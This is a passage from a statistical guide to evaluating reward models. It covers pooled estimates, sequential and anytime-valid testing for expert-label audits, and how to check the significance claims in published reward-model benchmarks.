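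Partial pooling is a compromise between ten separate estimates and one overall figure. It uses a hierarchical model like the one that Bowyer and colleagues use for prompts. The specialties' true accuracies come from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and each observed accuracy $\hat p_j$ adds sampling error with standard error $s$. The pooled estimate for specialty $j$ is

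$$\mu + w\,(\hat p_j - \mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose the average is 80% and the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Sampling error accounts for 7.3 points, and subtracting its variance from the observed variance leaves a $\tau$ of about 5 points. The weight $w$ is then 0.32. If the reward model gets 18 of 30 cardiology pairs right, or 60%, the pooled estimate is 73.6%, with an interval of about 65.5% to 81.7%. The Wilson interval from the cardiology labels alone is 42.3% to 75.4%.

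The narrower interval depends on the assumption that the specialties are interchangeable before the labels arrive, meaning that nobody has a reason to expect one to be worse than the others. If the reward model saw no paediatric cases in training, pulling its paediatric accuracy towards the average is a mistake. The method also needs an estimate of $\tau$, and ten specialties are barely enough to provide one. In this example $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to about 14 points, and the cardiology estimate would move from 80% to 64% over that range. A Bayesian analysis that averages over the possible values of $\tau$ gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty in $\tau$.

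Even when the assumptions hold, the intervals have the right coverage on average across specialties, not in each one. If the reward model's true accuracy in a specialty is low, the estimate will usually be too high. Partial pooling is therefore useful for describing a reward model's overall profile, but unsuitable for certifying it in a specialty where mistakes are dangerous. That specialty needs its own labels. Keller and colleagues' mixed models also rely on extra assumptions, though the researchers note that these models offer some ways to check them.

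### Checking the results before all the labels are in

Because expert labels arrive slowly, evaluators may test after every batch and stop once the result is significant. This raises the false-positive rate, since each test is another chance to find a difference between two equally accurate models. For tests at the 5% level, the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives a false-positive rate of 14.2% with five equally spaced tests and 37.4% with 100. The rate for five tests is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test includes the earlier labels.

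Medical researchers solved this problem decades ago, because they often want to end a trial early if a treatment clearly works. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts his calculation that ten unadjusted looks raise the rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at every look brings it back to 5%. Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at each look in this way. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as labels accumulate. For look $k$ of $K$, with equal spacing, the critical values of $z$ are

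$$\text{Pocock: } c_P \qquad\qquad \text{O'Brien–Fleming: } c_{OF}\sqrt{K/k}$$

With five looks, $c_P$ is 2.41 and $c_{OF}$ is 2.04, which gives these thresholds:

| Look | Pocock: $z$ | Pocock: p-value | O'Brien–Fleming: $z$ | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
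| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

With five looks and 80% power, Pocock's boundary raises the maximum number of labels by about 23% over a fixed design, and O'Brien–Fleming raises it by about 3%. Pocock's boundary is better when the lead might be large, since it allows an early stop, while O'Brien–Fleming is better when the hospital expects to need most of the labels anyway.

Looks do not have to be equally spaced. An alpha-spending function sets how much of the 5% the auditor may use by the time a given share of the labels has arrived, so a late batch changes the thresholds only slightly. But *Sequential Analysis* warns that the results so far must not influence the timing of the next look. The pairs should also reach the physicians in random order, because if all the cardiology cases came first, an audit that stopped early would compare the models on cardiology alone.

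### A two-look audit of the disagreements

Suppose the hospital labels only pairs on which A and B disagree, which make up 20% of the pool. A fixed design needs 164 labels for 90% power to detect a 5-point lead. A Pocock design with two looks uses a critical value of 2.178 at each look and needs up to 180 labels. The hospital stops after 90 labels if the physicians agree with one model on at least 56 of them. Otherwise it labels another 90 and declares a winner if the physicians agree with one model on at least 105 of the 180.

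| True lead | Chance of stopping at 90 labels | Average number of labels | Fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | 178 | 164 |
| 2.5 points | 15% | 166 | 164 |
| 5 points | 57% | 129 | 164 |
| 10 points | over 99% | 90 | 164 |

If A's lead is 5 points, the second look saves an average of 35 labels, or seven hours of physicians' time at 12 minutes per label. If the models are equal, it adds 14 labels.

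The hospital can reduce the average number of pairs it needs by also stopping when a significant result has become unlikely. Suppose it only wants to know whether A is better, and the physicians side with A on 40 of the first 90 pairs. A would then need 65 of the next 90, which has about a 4% chance of happening even if its true lead is 5 points. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023), stopping for futility does not raise the false-positive rate but does lower power. Trials typically stop when the chance of eventual success is below 10% to 20%.

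Early wins overstate the winner's lead. A can win at the first look only if its observed lead is at least 4.9 points, so if its true lead is 2.5 points, every early win shows a lead at least about twice the true one. The ordinary 95% interval is also too narrow after a planned early look. Replacing its multiplier of 1.96 with 2.178 gives intervals that are valid at both looks.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of vision-language models on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. When the models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually needed at most 40% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used them all. Because 40% is still 5,760 examples, far more than any expert audit uses, the percentages matter more here than the totals. Arviv and colleagues suggest using the method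 for human labelling too, but did not test this. They also did not correct for comparing many pairs of models. An audit that compares several models and has several looks at the data needs to correct for both the number of comparisons and the number of looks.

### Intervals that are valid whenever the audit stops

Sometimes the auditor can't plan the looks in advance, for instance because a physician may leave at any time. Anytime-valid methods let the auditor check after every label and stop for any reason. They use e-values, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as nonnegative statistics with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

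An e-value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each verdict at fair odds. To test for a 5-point lead for A, which would mean physicians side with A on 62.5% of disagreements, the gambler multiplies the money by $0.625/0.5 = 1.25$ when a physician sides with A and by $0.375/0.5 = 0.75$ when a physician sides with B. If the models are equally accurate, these bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore declare A the winner as soon as the money reaches £20. To allow for a lead in either direction, the gambler splits the £1 between a bet on A and a bet on B, so one of them has to grow about 40-fold to reach £20.

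The expected number of labels is roughly the logarithm of the target divided by the average growth per label, an approximation that *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) derives for likelihood-ratio tests of this kind. For a true lead of 5 points this gives

$$\frac{\ln 40}{0.625\ln 1.25 + 0.375\ln 0.75} = \frac{3.69}{0.0316} \approx 117$$

That is fewer labels on average than the two-look design needs, but some audits will need far more. If the models are equal, at least 95% of audits never reach the target, and the hospital would label all 400 disagreements in its pool without getting an answer. The bets also depend on a good guess at the lead. If the true lead is 2.5 points, the money does not grow on average.

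An interval that is valid at any stopping time comes from the same idea. The auditor calculates an e-value against each possible share $\pi$ of disagreements on which physicians side with A, and keeps every $\pi$ whose e-value is below 20. With $s$ verdicts for A out of $n$, a version that needs no guess at the lead spreads its bets evenly over all possible shares:

$$E_n(\pi) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^s(1-u)^{n-s}\,du}{\pi^s(1-\pi)^{n-s}}$$

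In the earlier example, physicians sided with A on 80 of 123 disagreements, and the ordinary interval for A's lead was 2.6 to 9.4 points. The anytime-valid interval is 0.2 to 11.1 points, about 60% wider. A planned design with two or three looks is therefore a better choice for most expert audits.

These bets assume that the pairs are independent. If one prompt produces several disagreements, multiplying the money after each label would count the same evidence more than once. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI systems read financial charts, bets once on each independent block of related items. In the hospital's audit, that means one bet per prompt, based on the average verdict for its pairs.

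## Checking the statistics in published reward-model evaluations

Readers of a published evaluation usually have only the accuracies, the number of pairs and a description of where the pairs came from. These are often enough to work out which differences could be due to chance.

### A legal reward model and its power statement

Franzone and colleagues report more statistics than most. They give Wilson intervals and a power calculation, use the exact McNemar test, repeat one training run with three seeds, and release each model's result on every pair. They trained existing language models on preference pairs and used the probability a model assigns to a response as that response's reward score. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gained the most, with its accuracy on legal pairs rising from 59.3% to 84.9%.

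Their power statement concerns a gain of 10 points, from 50% to 60%. They put the power above 99% with the 373 test pairs of ContextualJudgeBench, a general test of answers based on supplied documents, and at about 90% with their own 156 legal test pairs. They don't give a discordance rate, although the power depends heavily on it:

| Discordance rate | Power with 373 pairs | Power with 156 pairs |
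|---|---|---|
| 15% | over 99% | 90% |
| 20% | 99% | 80% |
| 40% | 87% | 51% |
| 50% | 78% | 42% |

The published figures are right if the trained and untrained models disagree on about 15% of pairs. Models with accuracies of 50% and 60% would disagree on 50% of pairs if their errors were unrelated.

Training can push the discordance rate even higher. Franzone and colleagues also tested Ministral-8B on 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law. Before training, it almost always preferred "Yes", so it was right on every question whose correct answer was "Yes" and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions. Its verdict changed on about 39% of the "Yes" questions and 74% of the "No" questions, so the overall discordance rate was more than 50%. At a rate of 60%, the power to detect a 10-point gain would be about 70% with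 373 pairs and 36% with 156.

The housing figures are also inconsistent, unless they come from different runs. The two accuracies after training average to the reported 70.4% only if about 140 of the 500 answers are "Yes". The untrained model would then have scored about 28%, not the reported 54.2%, and the gain would be about 42 points. If 54.2% is correct, about 270 answers are "Yes", the trained model should have scored about 67%, and the gain would be about 13 points. Neither gain matches the reported 16.2 points, but either would be significant if the 500 questions are independent.

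### Ten questions behind 156 pairs

The 1,220 legal pairs come from only 100 questions. For each question, Franzone and colleagues assembled six sets of documents, three with the passage containing the answer and three without it. Four language models answered from each set. The researchers then split the questions, not the pairs, into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They were right to do this, because it keeps the same question from appearing in both training and testing, but the 156 test pairs therefore come from about ten questions.

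Pairs from one question are closely related, partly because they share responses. With about 16 pairs per question, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would make the 156 pairs equivalent to about 63 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce that to 29, and 0.5 to 19.

The main comparison combines the validation and test pairs, giving 280 pairs from about 20 questions. The published Wilson interval for the best model runs from 80.4% to 88.7%. At a within-question correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 4.9 and the interval widens to 73.6%–92.0%.

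The table shows Ministral-8B's gains over its untrained version, in percentage points, with the same correction applied. The intervals include the t correction for 20 clusters. They are probably too wide, because the calculation treats the two versions' errors as unrelated.

| Training pairs | Gain | 95% interval, independent pairs | 95% interval, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.3 | 0.4 to 16.2 | −11.0 to 27.6 |
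| Legal | 2.6 | −5.5 to 10.7 | −17.0 to 22.2 |
| General and legal | 6.7 | −1.3 to 14.7 | −12.7 to 26.1 |
| Length-balanced legal | 22.5 | 15.2 to 29.8 | 4.8 to 40.2 |
| General and length-balanced legal | 25.6 | 18.5 to 32.7 | 8.3 to 42.9 |

Only the gains from length-balanced training remain significant at a correlation of 0.3. The largest would remain significant up to about 0.75. Another model, Gemma 2-2B, gained 19.3 and 19.6 points from the same two kinds of training, and those gains also remain significant at 0.3.

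The paper's evidence for its claim that general training pairs helped more than the original legal ones is much weaker. The gap for Ministral-8B is 5.7 points, with a standard error of about 6 points at a discordance rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3.

The trained model's gain on ContextualJudgeBench, from 56.8% to 72.7%, is more reliable. It would still be significant with a design effect of 5, even if the model's errors before and after training were unrelated. The researchers chose the training settings that scored best on the same 373 pairs, but with only 11 combinations to choose from, this probably inflated the gain by no more than a point or two.

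### What the length-balanced pairs test

In the original legal pairs, refusals average about 11 tokens and the answers they compete with about 100, so a reward model could do well or badly just by judging length. Franzone and colleagues therefore had the untrained Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses. They replaced each short refusal with a confident answer written without the documents if it was the rejected response, and with a longer refusal if it was the preferred one.

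The test pairs were rewritten in the same way as the training pairs, and 138 of the 156 test pairs belong to the two kinds that qualified for rewriting. A trained model might therefore score well partly by recognising the rewriter's style. Up to 91 of the length-balanced test pairs also contain a deliberately produced bad answer instead of a natural mistake.

Accuracy rose by 35.3 points on the test pairs, from 56.4% to 91.7%. Subtracting the test results from the combined results leaves a gain of only about 14 points on the 124 validation pairs. The difference between the two gains is surprisingly large. It would be about 2.9 standard errors if all the pairs were independent.

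Clustering could explain the difference, since each set has only about ten questions and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it to 1.3 standard errors. Or the researchers may not have rewritten the validation pairs, since they list computing time for rewriting the training and test pairs but not the validation pairs. In that case, the smaller gain would be the better guide to performance on natural responses. A new set of 50 or more questions with unedited responses would help settle this.

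### Labels from an AI judge

GPT-OSS-120B judged the legal responses with the help of reference answers written by experts. Franzone and colleagues checked its judgments with three other AI judges, whose assessments preserved the direction of 148 of the 156 test pairs. This is a useful consistency check, but it covers only the responses before rewriting, and the judges could all make the same legal error. The researchers call for validation by legal experts.

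The published intervals do not account for label error. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, the true gain would be 28.4 points instead of 25.6. If the same 5% all favoured the trained model, the true gain would be 15.6 points, and if 12.8% did, there would be no gain. One-sided errors are possible because the model learned from 940 pairs labelled by the same judge.

A lawyer might also object to the rule behind many of the labels. When the documents contain the answer, the rule ranks any attempt to answer above a refusal, even if the attempt is wrong. About a fifth of the attempts in this situation were not fully supported, correct and complete.

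Only four of the 156 test pairs depend on which answer is legally correct. A reward model that got all four right would have a Wilson interval from 51% to 100%. There is good evidence that training made Ministral-8B agree more often with the judge's labels on length-balanced pairs, but very little evidence on whether it can recognise a legal mistake.

### Gaps that no paired test could confirm

Franzone and colleagues also tested their models on 117 bar exam questions, where Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7% after training. That is a gain of five correct verdicts, from 66 to 71. Under the exact McNemar test, a gain of fewer than six cannot be significant.

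The approximate version of the test gives a quick check for any published comparison. If one model is right on $d$ more pairs than another, the lead is significant only when

$$\text{number of discordant pairs} < \left(\frac{d}{1.96}\right)^2$$

Dividing by the number of pairs gives the highest discordance rate at which the lead would be significant. If this rate is above the one expected from unrelated errors, the lead is almost certainly significant. If it is only 1% or 2%, the lead is probably not significant unless the models are nearly identical. For values in between, only a paired test can determine whether the lead is significant.

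In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained three reward models to resist superficial features such as padding, and compared each with a version trained on the same amount of ordinary data. They reported accuracies without confidence intervals. The percentages on their main test are consistent with a set of 967 pairs. The retrained Skywork model scored 77.97% against 77.56%, and this lead of four pairs is too small to be significant on the exact test at any discordance rate. The other two models led by about 30 and 24 pairs, which would be significant at discordance rates below 24% and 16% respectively. Two versions of one reward model may well agree that often, so those improvements could be real. The paper's claim that its method "consistently outperforms" the alternative is too strong for the Skywork model.

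### Which rankings in Personalized RewardBench are settled

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. It has 767 pairs on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and 1,074 on society and culture. Each pair comes from a different user, so clustering is less of a concern than in the legal benchmark. Human annotators, who were not the users themselves, rated the preferred response higher on the user's criteria in all but three of the 2,830 pairs, so the labels are at least consistent with the stated criteria.

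For six of the reward models, Ma and colleagues report Wilson intervals extending about 3 points on either side and conclude that the rankings are "statistically robust". The intervals are appropriate for each model's accuracy, but they don't test the gaps between models. For the society pairs, the published accuracies imply these thresholds:

| Neighbours in the ranking | Lead in pairs | Lead in points | Significant if the discordance rate is below |
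|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B over Skywork-8B | 33 | 3.1 | 26% |
| Skywork-8B over Skywork-3B | 29 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Skywork-3B over Skywork-1B | 14 | 1.3 | 4.8% |
| Skywork-1B over InternLM2-20B | 8 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| InternLM2-20B over InternLM2-1.8B | 122 | 11.4 | any rate |

Unrelated errors would produce discordance rates of about 40%. InternLM2-1.8B is therefore clearly last, as it is in the other two domains. Establishing the order of the top three requires paired tests, which Ma and colleagues could run on the verdicts they already have. The two smallest gaps are probably indistinguishable from chance. In the arts domain, the top two of these six models are only five pairs apart, too few for the exact test to separate them.

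Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model that also wrote the responses in the benchmark, scored highest in every domain. It judged six more of the 1,074 society pairs correctly than the next-best model, so the result there is close to a tie.

Ma and colleagues also reworded every response to test whether the reward models' accuracy depended on style. The largest change was a drop from 65.8% to 63.7%, which they call statistically flat because it is smaller than the 3-point margin of the confidence intervals. But that margin is for a single accuracy in one domain. The same reward model judged the same 2,830 pairs before and after rewording, so a 2.1-point drop is significant if rewording changes whether the model is right on fewer than about 32% of them. That seems likely, so the drop is probably real, although small. Some of the original accuracies in this check also differ from those in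 the main results. Skywork-8B's average is 62.0% in one place and 68.5% in the other, a larger difference than rewording made for any model.

Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in practice. They used six reward models to train a small language model or select among its responses, and compared the resulting rankings of the reward models with the benchmark's. The rank correlations were 0.26 for selecting responses and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than those of the two rival benchmarks, but the sample size for these correlations is six, regardless of how many pairs each reward model judged. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and one of 0.37 or more occurs by chance about a quarter of the time. The benchmark may be a good predictor, but testing that would require many more reward models.

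### Small subsets in RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The original RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, of which 358 are ordinary chat and 456 are hard chat. In the earlier example, the half-point gap between the two reward models on ordinary chat is only two pairs. Their 15-point gap on hard chat is 69 pairs, which would be significant at any discordance rate.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains, with 102 to 495 prompts in each. Its table of leading models gives scores without confidence intervals. On the 160 prompts about following precise instructions, the best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%, with a Wilson interval of 58.6% to 73.1%. The next best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made seven fewer correct choices and scored 61.9%. That gap is significant only if there are at most 12 prompts where one model is right and the other is wrong.

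The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the smallest domain counts as much as the largest. For the top model, this gives 84.1%, while weighting every prompt equally would give about 88.7%. The plain average also has a larger standard error, about 1.1 points instead of 0.7. The two smallest domains contain 14% of the prompts but contribute about two thirds of the variance. (One of them uses a more complicated score than accuracy, so these figures are approximate.)

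The top model leads the second by 2.0 points overall. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of that lead is about 1.1 points, so the lead falls just short of statistical significance. Third, fourth and fifth place are half a point apart.

Tests with labels from domain experts are much smaller. LEXam checked its AI judge against 150 expert grades, which covered only 50 answers. If researchers used those answers to compare two judges with a discordance rate of 20%, the minimum detectable difference would be about 17 points.

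### What to look for, and what to report

Miller suggests printing the number of questions and clusters next to every score, and giving the differences between models in a separate table. Reporting both the scores and the differences helps readers catch mistakes. For example, one of Miller's invented models scores 87.7% in one table and 86.7% in the next. The other model scores 83.6% and the reported difference is −3.1 points, so 86.7% is correct.

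For pairwise accuracy, the two discordant counts are more useful than the correlation, because readers can use them to rerun McNemar's test. A reader of any reward-model evaluation can ask:

- What population do the pairs represent, and did anyone filter or rewrite them?
- How many independent prompts, cases or users do the pairs come from?
- Who labelled the pairs, and how often do two labellers agree?
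- How many ties were there, and how did the evaluators count them?
- Do the intervals allow for clustering?
- On how many pairs was only the first model right, and on how many only the second? If the evaluators don't say, is the lead large enough to pass the quick check above?
- How many models, settings and subgroups did the evaluators try, and did they choose the winner on the same pairs?
- What difference could the test reliably detect, and at what discordance rate?

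For the hospital's audit, a results sentence that answers most of these questions could read:

> The test set had 300 pairs from 100 randomly drawn prompts, with one physician's label per pair and no ties. Reward model A agreed with the physicians on 78% of pairs (95% interval 71.5% to 83.3%) and reward model B on 72% (65.2% to 77.9%). A's lead was 6.0 points (−0.4 to 12.4, p = 0.06, paired and clustered by prompt). A alone was right on 39 pairs and B alone on 21.

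The hospital should add that, at the observed discordance rate of 20%, its audit had 80% power to detect only leads of about 9 points or more. If a second physician relabelled 100 of the pairs and agreed with the original label on 82, the hospital should report that figure alongside the two accuracies.
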